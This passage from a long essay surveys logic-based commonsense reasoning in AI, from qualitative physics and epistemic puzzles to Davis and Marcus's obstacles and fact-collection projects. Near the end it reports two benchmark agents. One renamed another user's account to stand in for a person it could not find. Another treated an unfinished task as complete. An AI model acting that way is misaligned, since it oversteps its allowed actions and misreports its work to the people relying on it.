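Reasoning about one activity at different levels of detail requires both kinds of common sense, and Davis and Marcus call this problem substantially unsolved. A person lowering a knife through a zucchini may also be chopping it, cooking dinner for four and getting to know a partner's parents. If the cook slices off a finger, the dinner may make a bad impression on the parents. To infer this, a program has to trace the consequences of a hand movement up to a relationship between families.

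### Springs and footballs

Physical situations break the five conditions as well. Coffee cools without anyone acting on it. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that opening a combination safe requires knowing the combination, whereas opening an ordinary safe only requires having the key. When a child knocks over a tower of blocks, the blocks go through a rapid, complicated series of collisions before coming to rest on the floor. Davis notes that a logic-based program may skip the details of the fall, but its axioms must still rule out the blocks turning into hummingbirds or briefly visiting Hawaii on the way down.

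Qualitative reasoning, the method behind rules such as "the higher the flame, the faster the water heats", was designed for continuous change. One of Davis's examples is a weight that slides back and forth on the end of a spring. The program records only whether the weight is left of its resting point, at it or right of it, and whether it is moving left, moving right or still. It has two rules: the position changes in the direction of motion, and the spring always forces the weight towards the resting point. Suppose the weight starts on the right and is still. The spring sets it moving left, and it has not stopped when it reaches the resting point, so it goes past. The spring then pushes it to the right until it stops and turns back. The same steps in mirror image return it to its starting state. The program can therefore derive the back-and-forth motion without figures for the weight's mass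 or the spring's stiffness. It cannot determine whether the swings get smaller, because it does not record how far the weight travels.

Researchers have used qualitative reasoning in programs that analyse failures in cars' electrical systems and generate control strategies for printing. But it describes everything by quantities that go up or down, and shapes do not reduce to a few such quantities. Davis and Marcus give the example of a basketball, which rolls smoothly in any direction, and an American football, which is pointed at both ends and rolls smoothly if its long axis is horizontal but not end over end. Working this out requires considering all three dimensions of the ball together. A small child who has played with both balls knows how they roll, but qualitative reasoning cannot represent this.

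A program that simulates physics exactly, as computer games do, can roll both balls, but it has the opposite weakness of needing complete information. Davis gives the example of shaking a closed can half full of sand. In logic, it is easy to infer that the sand stays in the can. A simulator would need the shape and position of every grain and the exact path of the can, and would then have to trace every collision. So logic is sometimes the best available method for physical common sense, even though it covers little of it.

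### The gardener's string

In 1978, Hayes proposed writing down the whole of naive physics in a single formal framework, with enough detail and enough facts about each concept to fix its meaning. A committee would divide the work into clusters of closely connected ideas, such as liquids, support, and inside and outside. Hayes wanted nobody to write a program until the theory was largely complete, because he thought the compromises needed to get a program running would spoil the theory. He expected that anyone who had found a good cluster would think of true statements faster than they could write them down.

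Researchers admired the proposal, but hardly anyone carried it out. Twenty years later Davis reported that the committee had never met and that, even counting generously, it was hard to think of more than a dozen AI researchers who had done such work. Davis, one of the few, had never experienced the rush of true statements. One difficulty was deciding what naive physics contains. Hayes told him he had once spent two hours arguing over whether a room contains the picture on its wall. Another was that people understand shapes they cannot describe. Everyone knows roughly how a screw's shape helps it do its job, but few could explain this without technical terms.

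Davis tested understanding by varying a situation slightly. A gardener protects a plant with a long, delicate stem by pushing a stake into the ground beside it and tying the plant to the stake with string. What would happen if the stake were only standing on the ground? What if the string were attached to the plant but not to the stake, or were much longer than the gap between them? Would a rubber band or a cobweb work instead of string? What if the stake were made of string? Most people can answer such questions at once, although they have never seen most of these cases. A program with a stored explanation of staking could describe the original plan and still fail on every variant. As far as Davis knew in 1998, nobody could automate these inferences or represent the knowledge behind them.

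Davis suggested working on microworlds, which are small, precisely defined ranges of physical behaviour, and judging each theory by whether it justified the obvious conclusions. He had built one for cutting solid objects and another for string, which he treated as a thin, flexible tube with a circular cross-section. Each worked on its own, but they could not be combined to describe cutting a piece of string. A partly cut string has a notch in it, so its cross-section is no longer a circle and the theory of string does not apply. He could avoid this by making the string divide the instant the blade enters it, which works for a finished cut but gives the wrong result when somebody cuts the string only halfway.

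By 2017 the logic-based work on everyday physics was still small and scattered, and Davis himself had done a good part of it. One result is that if someone lifts a cup partly full of water over an open pail and tilts it far enough, some of the water will end up in the pail. Describing how an empty cup moves takes a few lines of the situation calculus, but describing how water pours from a cup required a separate theory of liquids and containers.

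Logic therefore works well for a limited part of physical action, where one agent who knows all the relevant facts takes discrete steps with predictable results. This limit does not match the distinction between objects and people. Who has a library book on loan is a social fact, but it changes only when somebody borrows or returns the book, so a successor-state axiom can describe it as exactly as it describes the cup. The gardener's string involves only objects, yet logic does not handle it well.

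## Muddy children: the logic of what people know about each other

Logic gives an exact solution to a puzzle that is entirely about minds, though it struggles with the gardener's string, which involves none. In Davis and Marcus's version, three children, Alice, Bob and Carol, can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, and asks Alice whether hers is muddy. She says she doesn't know. He asks Bob, who doesn't know either. Carol then says that her own forehead is muddy, and the puzzle is to explain how she knows.

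### Knowledge and possible worlds

Logicians analyze such puzzles with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962. It starts from possible worlds, the different ways things could be. "Carol knows P" means that P is true in every world Carol cannot rule out.

The same definition covers knowledge about knowledge. In a card game that Davis uses as an example, John cannot see whether Sara holds the king of spades. He cannot rule out a world in which she has it or a world in which she doesn't, so he does not know which is the case. But Sara has looked at her cards, so in both of these worlds she knows. It follows that John knows that Sara knows whether she has the king:

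K_John(K_Sara(king) ∨ K_Sara(¬king))

Here K_John(P) means that John knows P. The definition also explains how someone can know that he is in Sacramento but not that he is in the capital of California. If he thinks the capital is Los Angeles, he cannot rule out a world in which Sacramento is not the capital.

A group has common knowledge of P if everyone in it knows P, everyone knows that everyone knows P, and so on without end. Whether a group has common knowledge can depend on how we describe the group. Davis imagines two classmates who play the same online game under false names and don't recognise each other. As players they have common knowledge that a monster is attacking, but as classmates they do not.

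### From eight worlds to four

Let 1 stand for a muddy forehead and 0 for a clean one, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol. In world 101, for example, Alice and Carol are muddy and Bob is clean. Eight worlds are possible at the start, and each statement removes some of them.

| Statement | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, 000 |
| Father: at least one of you is muddy | 000 | 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 |
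| Alice: I don't know | 100 | 111, 110, 101, 011, 010, 001 |
| Bob: I don't know | 110, 010 | 111, 101, 011, 001 |

In 100, Alice would see two clean foreheads and realise that hers was muddy. She doesn't know, so the world is not 100. Now suppose that Carol is clean. If Bob sees that Alice is muddy, the world must be 110 or 100, and Alice's answer has removed 100, so Bob would know that he is muddy. If he sees that Alice is clean, the world must be 010 or 000, and their father has removed 000, so again Bob would know. Bob says he doesn't know, which removes 110 and 010, the last two worlds in which Carol is clean. She is muddy in all four that are left, so she can work out that she is muddy without seeing the others' foreheads.

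If all three children are muddy, each sees two muddy foreheads and already knows that somebody is muddy, but the father's announcement is still essential. Without it, 000 would stay on the list. Alice could not then tell 100 from 000, so her answer would remove nothing, and neither would Bob's. Before the announcement, the children lack common knowledge that somebody is muddy. Carol cannot rule out 110, in 110 Bob could not rule out 100, and in 100 Alice could not rule out 000. So Carol does not know that Bob knows that Alice knows that somebody is muddy. The announcement makes it common knowledge that somebody is muddy, because all three children hear it together.

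The procedure is mechanical enough for a program to carry out. *Beyond Memorization* (2026), a study of how language models handle such puzzles, uses a program that eliminates possible worlds to determine the correct answers.

The method works partly because only information changes. Nobody wipes a forehead, so each answer only shortens the list of possible worlds, and the frame problem does not arise. The method also requires that everyone reasons perfectly and that everyone knows this. Suppose the true world is 110, and Bob could work out that he is muddy but is distracted and hasn't done so. He says he doesn't know, so Carol removes 110 from the list and declares that she is muddy when she is clean.

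The puzzle takes deeper reasoning when more children are muddy. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) gives each person a limited depth of reasoning. Knowing that Bob knows something takes a depth of 1, and knowing that Bob knows that Alice knows it takes a depth of 2. Following another child's "I don't know" uses up one unit of depth. If k children are muddy, a child can solve the puzzle only if she has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that she has it. Carol therefore needs a depth of 2 when all three are muddy, and with ten muddy children each would need 9. To be sure of succeeding, she must also know that another muddy child has a depth of at least k − 2, that this child knows of one with k − 3, and so on. Within their depth, the people in this logic still draw every conclusion that follows from what they know.

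### The teacher's problem

This last assumption is called logical omniscience, and it follows from the definition of knowledge. If P and "if P then Q" are both true in every world that Carol cannot rule out, then Q is also true in all of them, so she knows Q. The same reasoning applies to each step of a proof, so she knows everything that follows from what she knows, however many steps the proof takes.

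Davis and Marcus use two examples to show when this matters. Theories of knowledge can represent well what poker players know about the deal and about one another's knowledge, because it is reasonable to treat the players as thinking the situation through completely. But there is no workable theory of a teacher thinking about what the pupils don't understand and how to make them understand it.

Suppose a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. In epistemic logic, the pupil already knows that the sum is 5/6, because that is true in every possible world, so there is nothing to teach. The logic also cannot describe a helpful explanation, because explaining how to add fractions does not remove any possible worlds, as the father's announcement did for Carol.

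Davis considers the alternatives and finds them unsatisfactory too. If we assume nothing about how well people reason, our theory would predict almost nothing. It would allow someone to know that Paris is in France and London is in England, but not that London is in England and Paris is in France. If we assume that people reason imperfectly, they must at some point miss an obvious conclusion, because a long proof is only a series of small steps. We also cannot equate what people know with what has a short proof, because people manage to follow conversations that may take long chains of reasoning to understand. Conversely, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, such as a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and we cannot assume that everyone knows the solution.

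*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) still described the task as finding the right balance between idealisation and the abilities of the people in the model. One long-standing proposal, awareness logic, counts something as explicit knowledge only if it follows from what a person knows and the person is also aware of it. The pupil therefore does not count as explicitly knowing theorems she has never thought about. But if she knows the rules for fractions and somebody asks whether the answer might be 5/6, she becomes aware of that possibility and immediately counts as knowing that it is right. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) starts from this consequence and tries to refine the definition.

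Davis thinks we need a detailed theory of what various kinds of people know and which inferences they can make, perhaps fact by fact. Writers rely on something like this when they make different assumptions about the readers of a children's story and the readers of a mathematical article. Nothing close to such a theory exists. In this respect, social common sense really is harder for logic than physical common sense, because only a theory of people has to describe mistakes in reasoning.

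### Wanting and intending

Epistemic logic establishes that Carol knows she is muddy, but it does not predict whether she will wash. To predict that, a program needs to represent what she wants and intends.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, analysed intention by asking when a person may give up a goal. Their logic includes the persistent goal. If G_a(p) means that person a has p as a goal, and B_a(p) means that a believes p, Davis's version of the definition amounts to this:

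persistent_a(p) ⇔ G_a(later p) ∧ B_a(¬p) ∧ [(B_a(p) ∨ B_a(□¬p)) comes before ¬G_a(later p)]

This means a wants p to become true, believes it is not true yet, and will not give up the goal before believing either that p has come true or that it never will (□ means "always"). Suppose Ann has a persistent goal that Ben forgive her. She will pursue it even after learning that she never wronged him, as long as she thinks he might still forgive her. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call this fanatical commitment. Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker commitment, which would let Ann drop the goal under a stated condition, such as no longer believing she had let Ben down.

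BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Rao and Georgeff model a person with three sets of possible worlds: those she believes possible, those that match her goals, and those that match what she has committed to doing. Each world is a tree of possible futures, like the trees in the situation calculus. She intends something if it is true in every world in the third set.

Rao and Georgeff illustrate this with a patient who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. A poorly designed logic would imply that anyone with this belief who intends to have a filling also intends to suffer pain. They avoid this by allowing goal and intention worlds that correspond to nothing the patient believes possible, including one in which the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. All her intention worlds include the filling, but not all of them include the pain, so she intends only the filling. When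 people judge one another, they constantly make the same distinction between setting out to hurt someone and hurting them as a side effect. The logic also distinguishes between a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries.

These logics are better suited to building an agent than to understanding one. Rao and Georgeff (1995) had in mind software to manage things like air traffic and telecommunications networks. Such a program usually gets its goals from a person and looks for a plan it can carry out. Davis points out that someone trying to understand another person often has to infer the goal, can seldom work out the whole plan, and may see that the plan will fail. Anyone who reads about the 1911 theft of the Mona Lisa infers that the thief wanted to have the painting and stay out of prison, and that the museum, having failed to keep it safe, wanted it back. To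 make these inferences, a program would need a theory of which goals are plausible.

### Mary's tact

In *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents*, Belkaid and Sabouret (2014) applied belief, desire and intention to reasoning about somebody else. Their program plays the recruiter in practice job interviews for young unemployed people. Beliefs in this model have degrees. If someone considers five worlds possible and it is raining in four of them, they believe with certainty 0.8 that it is raining.

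Belkaid and Sabouret explain the model with a conversation between two friends. Mary is about to visit her home town, where she will see her father. John has recently lost his. The program starts with six facts, each of which they mark as an input:

- Mary wants to talk about her holidays, with strength 0.77.
- She believes that telling John about visiting her home town and her father would achieve this (certainty 0.8).
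- She believes that mentioning only the home town would also achieve it (0.8).
- She is sure that John has lost his father (1).
- She believes that, if he has, he wants nobody to talk to him about fathers. Her certainty is 0.76, and the strength of John's wish is 0.8.
- She believes that saying she will visit her father amounts to talking about fathers (0.8).

The program uses John's loss and its likely effect on him to derive Mary's belief that John wants to avoid the subject. Belkaid and Sabouret give this belief a certainty of 1, although one of the premises has a certainty of 0.76. The averaging formula they describe, (k + k′)/4 + 0.5, would give 0.94. Both figures are above 0.75, the threshold for a strong belief, so the reasoning can continue.

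Mary now adopts John's wish as her own. In the model, people come to want what someone they like wants, but the six inputs do not include how much Mary likes John. If her liking for him is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, the averaging formula gives her wish to avoid the subject a strength of (0.8 + 0.6)/4 + 0.5 = 0.85.

A desire becomes a goal if its strength is above 0.7, the person thinks it achievable, and it does not conflict with something they want more. Both remarks about the holidays have a strength of 0.77, because each would achieve what Mary wants. But mentioning her father conflicts with her wish to avoid the subject, which has a strength of 0.85, so the program rejects that remark. Her goal is to tell John about the home town without mentioning her father. If she liked John only to degree 0.2, her wish to avoid the subject would have a strength of 0.75, and this test would no longer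 stop her from mentioning her father.

So logic can express a tactful omission and the reasons for it. But a person typed in that a bereaved man may not want to hear about other people's fathers, and even that talking about visiting one's father is talking about fathers, so the program did not have to discover either fact. The inputs also leave out that John's loss was recent, so Mary would avoid the subject just as carefully thirty years later. Physical reasoning in logic depends on typed-in facts too, such as that the shelf has room for the cup. But one can check that fact, whereas it is hard to say what would make 0.76 right and 0.6 wrong.

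Belkaid and Sabouret tested the recruiter on 30 volunteers who pretended to be applying for a secretarial job and reported their feelings by moving sliders. One version of the recruiter was meant to put them at ease, one asked ordinary questions and one asked embarrassing questions. The embarrassing questions produced more stress than the ordinary ones, but the version meant to put people at ease also caused more embarrassment than the one that asked ordinary questions. The test shows that the choice of questions affected how people said they felt. It did not measure whether the program's conclusions about the candidates were correct.

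### How far the formalising had got

In his 2017 survey of logic-based work on common sense, Davis described roughly similar progress on minds and objects. He considered representation close to a solved problem only for time. He grouped space, physics and folk psychology together as domains where researchers had done considerable work but much remained unknown. He judged that little was known about how to represent common sense about either social institutions or biology.

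Knowledge and belief were the best understood parts of folk psychology. Researchers had also worked on plans, goals and emotions. There was a large literature on the logic of game theory, though Davis found it often far from common sense. He thought dealing with other people was probably the most complex thing that anyone does regularly.

Researchers have also studied some problems far more than others. Davis and Marcus say that logicians had analysed the muddy children in a dozen variants and half a dozen logics, while nobody knew how to represent the threat in *The Godfather*. They make a similar complaint about space, where more than a thousand papers on qualitative reasoning had very little connection with any commonsense problem that might ever arise. Part of the gap in both areas therefore comes from what researchers chose to study, and that part is not evidence that logic is unsuitable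 for reasoning about people.

### What Sam thinks is in the bag

Most of these logics start with a person's beliefs and work out what follows. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, try to derive the beliefs themselves from what the person has seen and heard, in what order and from whom. In their main example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". If Sam has seen only the label, she believes the bag contains chocolate. If a friend she trusts has told her that it contains popcorn and to ignore the label, she believes it contains popcorn. If she has never come across the bag, she has no belief about it, which is different from having a false one.

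Their model represents each possible account of Sam's beliefs as a diagram, with links from Sam to the things she has seen, heard and come to believe. The observer gives each candidate a score f between 0 and 1 for how well it fits her history and behaviour, and keeps the best. In their demonstration program, the observer's confidence after considering several candidates is

C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

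If two candidate explanations score 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so a plausible rival raises it. Gurney and Marsella accept that the confidence measures whether Sam's behaviour makes sense, not whether the chosen explanation is the only correct one. When the friend has a trust value of 0.90, the program outputs that Sam expects popcorn, with confidence 0.942. Without the friend's trustworthiness and the advice about the label, it outputs chocolate, with confidence 0.752.

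This usefully extends the logic behind the muddy children, which in its standard form treats every announcement as true and has no natural way to represent how much Sam trusts a friend. But a person still supplies the trust value and the list of what Sam has seen and heard. In the worked example, the observer also sees Sam treat the bag as though it contained popcorn. Gurney and Marsella leave open how the observer comes up with candidates and how to score them, and they have not tested the model on people.

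Logic can thus express a good deal of common sense about people, including what they know about one another, what they intend and why they keep quiet. It most clearly lacks a way to describe limited understanding, such as the pupil's. But even when logic can express an inference, a program still needs the premises and a way to work out which inference to draw. Mary's program had only six facts, all of them relevant. A program that knew as much about John as a friend does would have to identify, among thousands of facts, that his father's death bears on a chat about holidays. Bar-Hillel raised this problem about McCarthy's trip to the airport, and the logic of belief and desire does not solve it.

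## The horse's head in The Godfather: Davis and Marcus's five obstacles

People pick out the relevant facts so quickly that they seldom notice doing it. In the 1972 film *The Godfather*, the Hollywood producer Jack Woltz refuses to give a part to a singer whom a Mafia family protects, and later wakes up with the severed head of his prize stallion in his bed. Nobody explains why it is there, but viewers see at once that the family's lawyer, Tom Hagen, is warning Woltz to cooperate because the family can kill him as easily as it killed his horse. Davis and Marcus, a computer scientist and a psychologist at New York University, used this scene in 2015 to show how much reasoning an obvious conclusion can take. They judged that no program of the time was close to being able to do this reasoning. At best, a program could follow the characters in a film and recognise simple actions such as sitting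 down or opening a door.

### What the viewer understands

Davis and Marcus write out the viewer's understanding as one long sentence, with each clause nested inside the one before. From the outside in, its parts are these:

- While planning, Hagen foresaw how Woltz would react.
- Woltz would realise that Hagen was behind the head in his bed, and for what purpose.
- The purpose was to make Woltz realise something further.
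- This was that Hagen could easily have him killed if he went on refusing.

The sentence contains three mental states (Hagen's foresight and Woltz's two realisations), a purpose, and two hypotheticals (what Hagen could arrange and what happens if Woltz refuses). The events also have an order in time: Hagen plans, somebody places the head, Woltz finds it, Woltz decides, and somebody may kill him. The threat of being killed makes Woltz give in, which removes the need to kill him.

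Each part affects what we expect Woltz to do. If he thought a madman had killed the horse for no reason, he would see no point in hiring the singer. If he recognised a threat but not who had made it, he would be frightened without knowing what to do. If Hagen had only wanted revenge for the refusal, Woltz would have nothing to gain by cooperating.

### Domains that researchers only partly understand

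Davis and Marcus name five major obstacles to building a satisfactory commonsense reasoner. The first is that researchers are far from fully understanding some domains it would have to reason about, including physical processes, knowledge and communication, plans and goals, and interpersonal interactions. The paper therefore does not support the idea that machines already had common sense about objects and lacked it only about people.

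Davis and Marcus's four examples of substantial progress are reasoning about categories, time, actions, and quantities that rise and fall. These do not divide into people and objects either. The categories include people as well as dogs and mammals. Galileo, for example, was a physicist, a native of Pisa and a person charged with heresy. The first example of a rising quantity is a price, and it depends on a fact about buyers, who usually buy fewer items when the price goes up.

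A second list, of neglected domains, is mostly about people, comprising social institutions, much of folk psychology, and biology. Understanding the horse's head scene requires some of this neglected knowledge. Viewers have to know that a producer can decide who appears in his films, and that a Mafia family does not expect the police to stop it. They also need a little physics, since somebody must have carried a heavy, dripping object up to a sleeping man without waking him.

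Progress in the physical domain has been slow too. Davis and Marcus built a logical model of containers for a reasoner with very incomplete information, and it needed knowledge of objects, time, geometry, actions and each object's history. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (January 2025), they called their solution "hardly elegant" and said they had not yet seen anyone else tackle this kind of problem.

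Simulating the situation would avoid such analysis, but Davis and Marcus say this requires detailed information, a task that involves prediction, an accurate physical model, and a use for a precise prediction. A vase sliding off a shelf may meet these conditions, but the Woltz scene meets none of them. The viewer has to explain the head rather than predict it, there is no accurate model of a film producer, nobody can measure Woltz's state of mind, and it is enough to know that he will probably give in. Simulation can therefore help with some problems about objects, but rarely with problems about people.

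Language models offer a more general way round the problem, because their developers need no theory of containers or threats. Davis and Marcus describe this as the hope that common sense will "emerge" from enough data. They accept that newer models no longer made the specific mistakes that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had made. But one OpenAI model that Davis tested gave an answer in which an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, though that side always faces away from it. The model also confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing.

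Those models are now out of date, but some researchers still made similar complaints in 2026. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks language models make many mistakes when a question involves a map or a physical scene. In the same article, Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that nobody designed these models for everyday jobs such as folding clothes. Yann LeCun, formerly a chief scientist at Meta, considers them a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His new company is building world models, systems meant to learn by observing the world and to simulate the results of actions. These complaints about space and objects are hard to reconcile with the 2020 claim that neural networks had already captured physical common sense, though they do not show that language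 models understand people any better.

### The logic hidden in a simple scene

Situations that seem straightforward can turn out to have a complicated logical structure, and this is the obstacle that Davis and Marcus illustrate with the horse's head. In a rough shorthand, the viewer's understanding is

foresaw(Hagen, realise(Woltz, purpose(Hagen, head-in-bed, realise(Woltz, refuse(Woltz) → can-kill(Hagen, Woltz)))))

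where purpose(x, a, p) means that x did a in order to bring about p. Writing this down takes one line, but the line is not yet a usable representation. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Once Woltz gives in, it would therefore be just as true that if he refuses, Hagen will send him flowers. The shorthand also makes Hagen's power to kill depend on the refusal, when Hagen has that power anyway and the refusal only gives him a reason to use it. Somebody has to decide where the "if" belongs, and what follows from a purpose or a realisation.

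Logicians understand some of these relations well. For many others, Davis and Marcus say, nobody knows even in principle how to represent them for a computer or what would count as reasoning about them correctly. Poker players, whom we can treat as perfect reasoners, are an example of the first kind, and the teacher with a confused pupil is an example of the second. Hagen's case is closer to the teacher's, because his plan depends on what a furious and frightened man will work out before he picks up the telephone. Even when the principles are clear, a program still has to carry out the reasoning efficiently.

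Physical descriptions also nest, but a program can often collapse the layers. If a key is in a purse and the purse is in a car, then the key is in the car, and the program can ignore the purse for many questions. Beliefs do not collapse like this. If Ann thinks that Ben thinks the shop is shut, it does not follow that Ann thinks it is shut, or that it is shut, so a program has to keep every layer. Physical scenes have hidden complexity too, mostly in shapes and continuous motion, but nested beliefs make reasoning about people harder for logic.

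A language model needs no such notation, and it may well explain the horse's head correctly. But the film is more than fifty years old, and the model's training text probably contains many explanations of the scene that it can repeat. A bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 avoids this problem. The first of the ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* is to watch a mainstream film that the system has never seen, without reading any reviews. The system must follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise the film without inventing anything, and explain the characters' conflicts and motivations and how they change. Marcus (2022) had already offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human abilities. The list of tests, which he drew up with Davis, began with films and novels.

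In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is weak evidence that current systems would fail the film task, because he is a party to the bet and did not describe any attempt at that task.

Some researchers combine the two methods. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe programs in which a language model translates a question into logical formulas and a separate solver works out what follows from them. They report that such programs can correctly handle theory-of-mind problems. Unlike with the program about Mary's tact, nobody has to type in the premises. But the solver can only work with the formulas it is given, and logicians have agreed on formulas for puzzles about who knows what but not for Hagen's threat.

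### Conclusions that may turn out to be wrong

Almost all commonsense reasoning is plausible reasoning, which reaches conclusions that are reasonable on the evidence but not certain. Davis and Marcus list many forms of it, including using unreliable data, applying rules that usually hold, assuming that the available information is complete, drawing conclusions from what is missing, and arguing from similar or typical cases. Researchers have developed theories for several of these, including probability theory and default logic, but nobody has worked out how to do them all acceptably well in all everyday situations, or how to combine them.

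A physical example is a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen. A cold-water knob is partly in view, so a viewer concludes that a hot-water knob is hidden behind the dish rack. The viewer also assumes that there is a table under the yellow tablecloth and that pegs or hooks hold up the scissors on the wall. These conclusions come from what kitchens are usually like, and any of them could be false.

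Woltz has to combine more kinds of evidence. The head appeared soon after he refused Hagen, which suggests who sent it. Nobody demanded money, so money is probably not the motive. People who make threats of this kind tend to carry them out, but Hagen might be bluffing. Nothing in the kitchen example corresponds to a bluff, since the dish rack hides the knob without any intent to mislead. Plausible reasoning is therefore harder about people than about objects, at least when the people have a reason to deceive.

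A neural network has no separate mechanism for each form of plausible reasoning. It produces one set of probabilities from everything in its input, so in a sense it integrates these forms automatically, but the results are uneven. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models with and without additional training in reasoning. The reasoning models were nearly perfect where everyday inference follows textbook logic, but agreed with everyday reasoning much less where the two diverge.

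A threat illustrates this divergence well. Hagen's message is that Woltz will die if he refuses. In textbook logic, it does not follow that Woltz will live if he agrees, because the message covers only refusal. But Woltz naturally assumes that he will, and the threat would be useless if he did not. A system that drew only valid inferences would miss the reason for making a threat at all.

Tenenbaum (2026) cites the "jagged frontier" of language models, where successes and failures occur side by side, as a reason to try another approach. Young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without language, so Tenenbaum starts from tested theories of how minds think before they have it. These include Bayesian models, which use the rules of probability to revise beliefs in light of evidence. Such a model could combine the timing of the head and the chance of a bluff in one calculation, if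 someone could supply the probabilities.

### The long tail

A few situations are very common, while a vast number of others are each very rare. Davis and Marcus call the rare ones the long tail and introduce it with three-word phrases. "Of the year" appears constantly, but "moldy blueberry soda" had no results on Google in June 2015, though anyone who reads English understands it immediately. Such phrases are easy to find. For example, one book review contained at least eight that Google found nowhere else, excluding phrases with names.

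The long tail makes early progress misleading. Suppose that ten common problems account for half of a robot waiter's difficulties, and 5,000 equally likely rare ones account for the other half. A programmer who deals with the ten common problems has covered 50 per cent of the cases, but dealing with ten of the rare ones adds only 0.1 percentage points. Davis and Marcus see this pattern in much of AI, where progress is rapid up to a mediocre level and then becomes ever slower.

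Davis and Marcus conjecture that common sense has a long tail in two respects: many facts are rarely mentioned in texts, and many are rarely needed. Few texts warn against serving wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, and a waiter will seldom need the warning. They also say that a cleaning robot that meets a cat should not run it over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf. A more purely social example would be a guest who asks for a second glass of wine and sets it in front of the chair where her late husband used to sit. A sensible waiter would leave that glass alone, even if he usually clears away glasses that nobody is drinking from.

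Rare physical events at least obey the same laws as common ones. Wine covers a cockroach much as it covers an olive. The meaning of the second glass depends on the history of one marriage, and every guest has a different history, so the tail of rare cases is longer for people than for objects. But writers say more about motives than about how objects behave, so text may help a system that learns from it more with the widow than with the cockroach.

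Language models handle the tail much better than any list of rules because they respond to sentences that nobody has written before. In 2025 Davis and Marcus replied that developers could fix any one mistake but that new ones kept turning up. Belle and Marcus say this happens because neural networks struggle when conditions differ from those in their training data. 蒋 describes one such case, a 2024 study of a model trained on directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour.

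Davis and Marcus found a social example in *TheAgentCompany*, a test in which language models attempted 175 office tasks with simulated colleagues. One agent could not find the person it needed to question on the chat system, so it renamed another user to that person's name. Another agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, was told to speak to Chen Xinyi, and considered the job finished without doing so. Physical common sense would not have prevented either mistake. The best model completed only 24 per cent of the tasks, but the models dated from 2024, so the kinds of mistake are now more informative than the score.

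Tests give little idea of how much of the long tail of rare situations remains a problem. In 2015 Davis and Marcus complained that there were essentially no benchmarks for common sense. By 2024 Davis had surveyed 139 of them, but *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists narrow coverage among the faults he found. A fixed set of questions can contain only a tiny sample of rare situations, and those situations stop being rare for a model once it trains on the published questions.

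### Collecting facts by the million

Before language models, the usual answer to the long tail was to collect as many facts as possible. Cyc, the largest attempt to do this by hand, was supposed to take ten years. Lenat's team planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles and everything a reader would need to know to understand them. Davis and Marcus say the team seems to have quietly dropped this goal early on. The public version of 2012 contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation, so outsiders could not tell how much common sense Cyc contained. Researchers who tried to use a larger version found more than 20,000 separate sub-theories. These were arranged up to 50 levels deep in some areas, and some were almost empty.

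Other projects extracted facts from the Web automatically. From the phrase "pianists such as Evgeny Kissin and Yuja Wang", a program can infer that both people are pianists. Using patterns like this, a system called Probase assembled 2.8 million concepts, and its statements that one thing is a kind of another were 92 per cent accurate. NELL, a program that had been extracting facts from the Web since 2010, had collected 89 million candidate facts by 2015 but assigned high confidence to only about two million. It listed 9,047 amphibians but no poems, and it classified "Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch" as a single scientist with 99.6 per cent confidence. Davis and Marcus were impressed that word patterns could achieve so much, but thought they were unlikely to be enough for common sense.

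Volunteers supplied more sensible facts than web mining did. When Davis and Marcus queried ConceptNet, a collection of volunteers' contributions, for things made of wood, it returned paper, tables, chairs and pencils. A web-mining system's results had included "this one" and "all". But the volunteers had not distinguished between different meanings of a word. ConceptNet used "cook" for both the person and the activity, and recorded that a cook is used for satisfying hunger. Davis and Marcus imagine that this could lead a well-meaning robot to fricassee the cook.

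ConceptNet also stored each fact as a link between two things, which causes particular trouble for facts about people. It had a link recording that a restaurant is used for satisfying hunger, and it could have another recording that a restaurant is used for making money. Neither link can show that the customers get the food and the owner gets the money. Two things are enough for "a table is made of wood," but facts about human dealings often need at least a third, the person who benefits.

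Even a perfect collection might not be enough. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) compare programs such as Cyc to calculators, which produce conclusions when somebody enters facts and presses a button. The user decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. When we tell a person to use common sense, we want them to apply what they know at the right moment, usually because something unexpected has interrupted a routine. The robot waiter needs to stop pouring when it sees the cockroach, so it must recognize that the glass is unusual before it looks up anything about insects. The same ability would make it hesitate before clearing away the widow's second glass, so the gap that Brachman and Levesque identify affects common sense about both people and objects.

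### How general a rule should be

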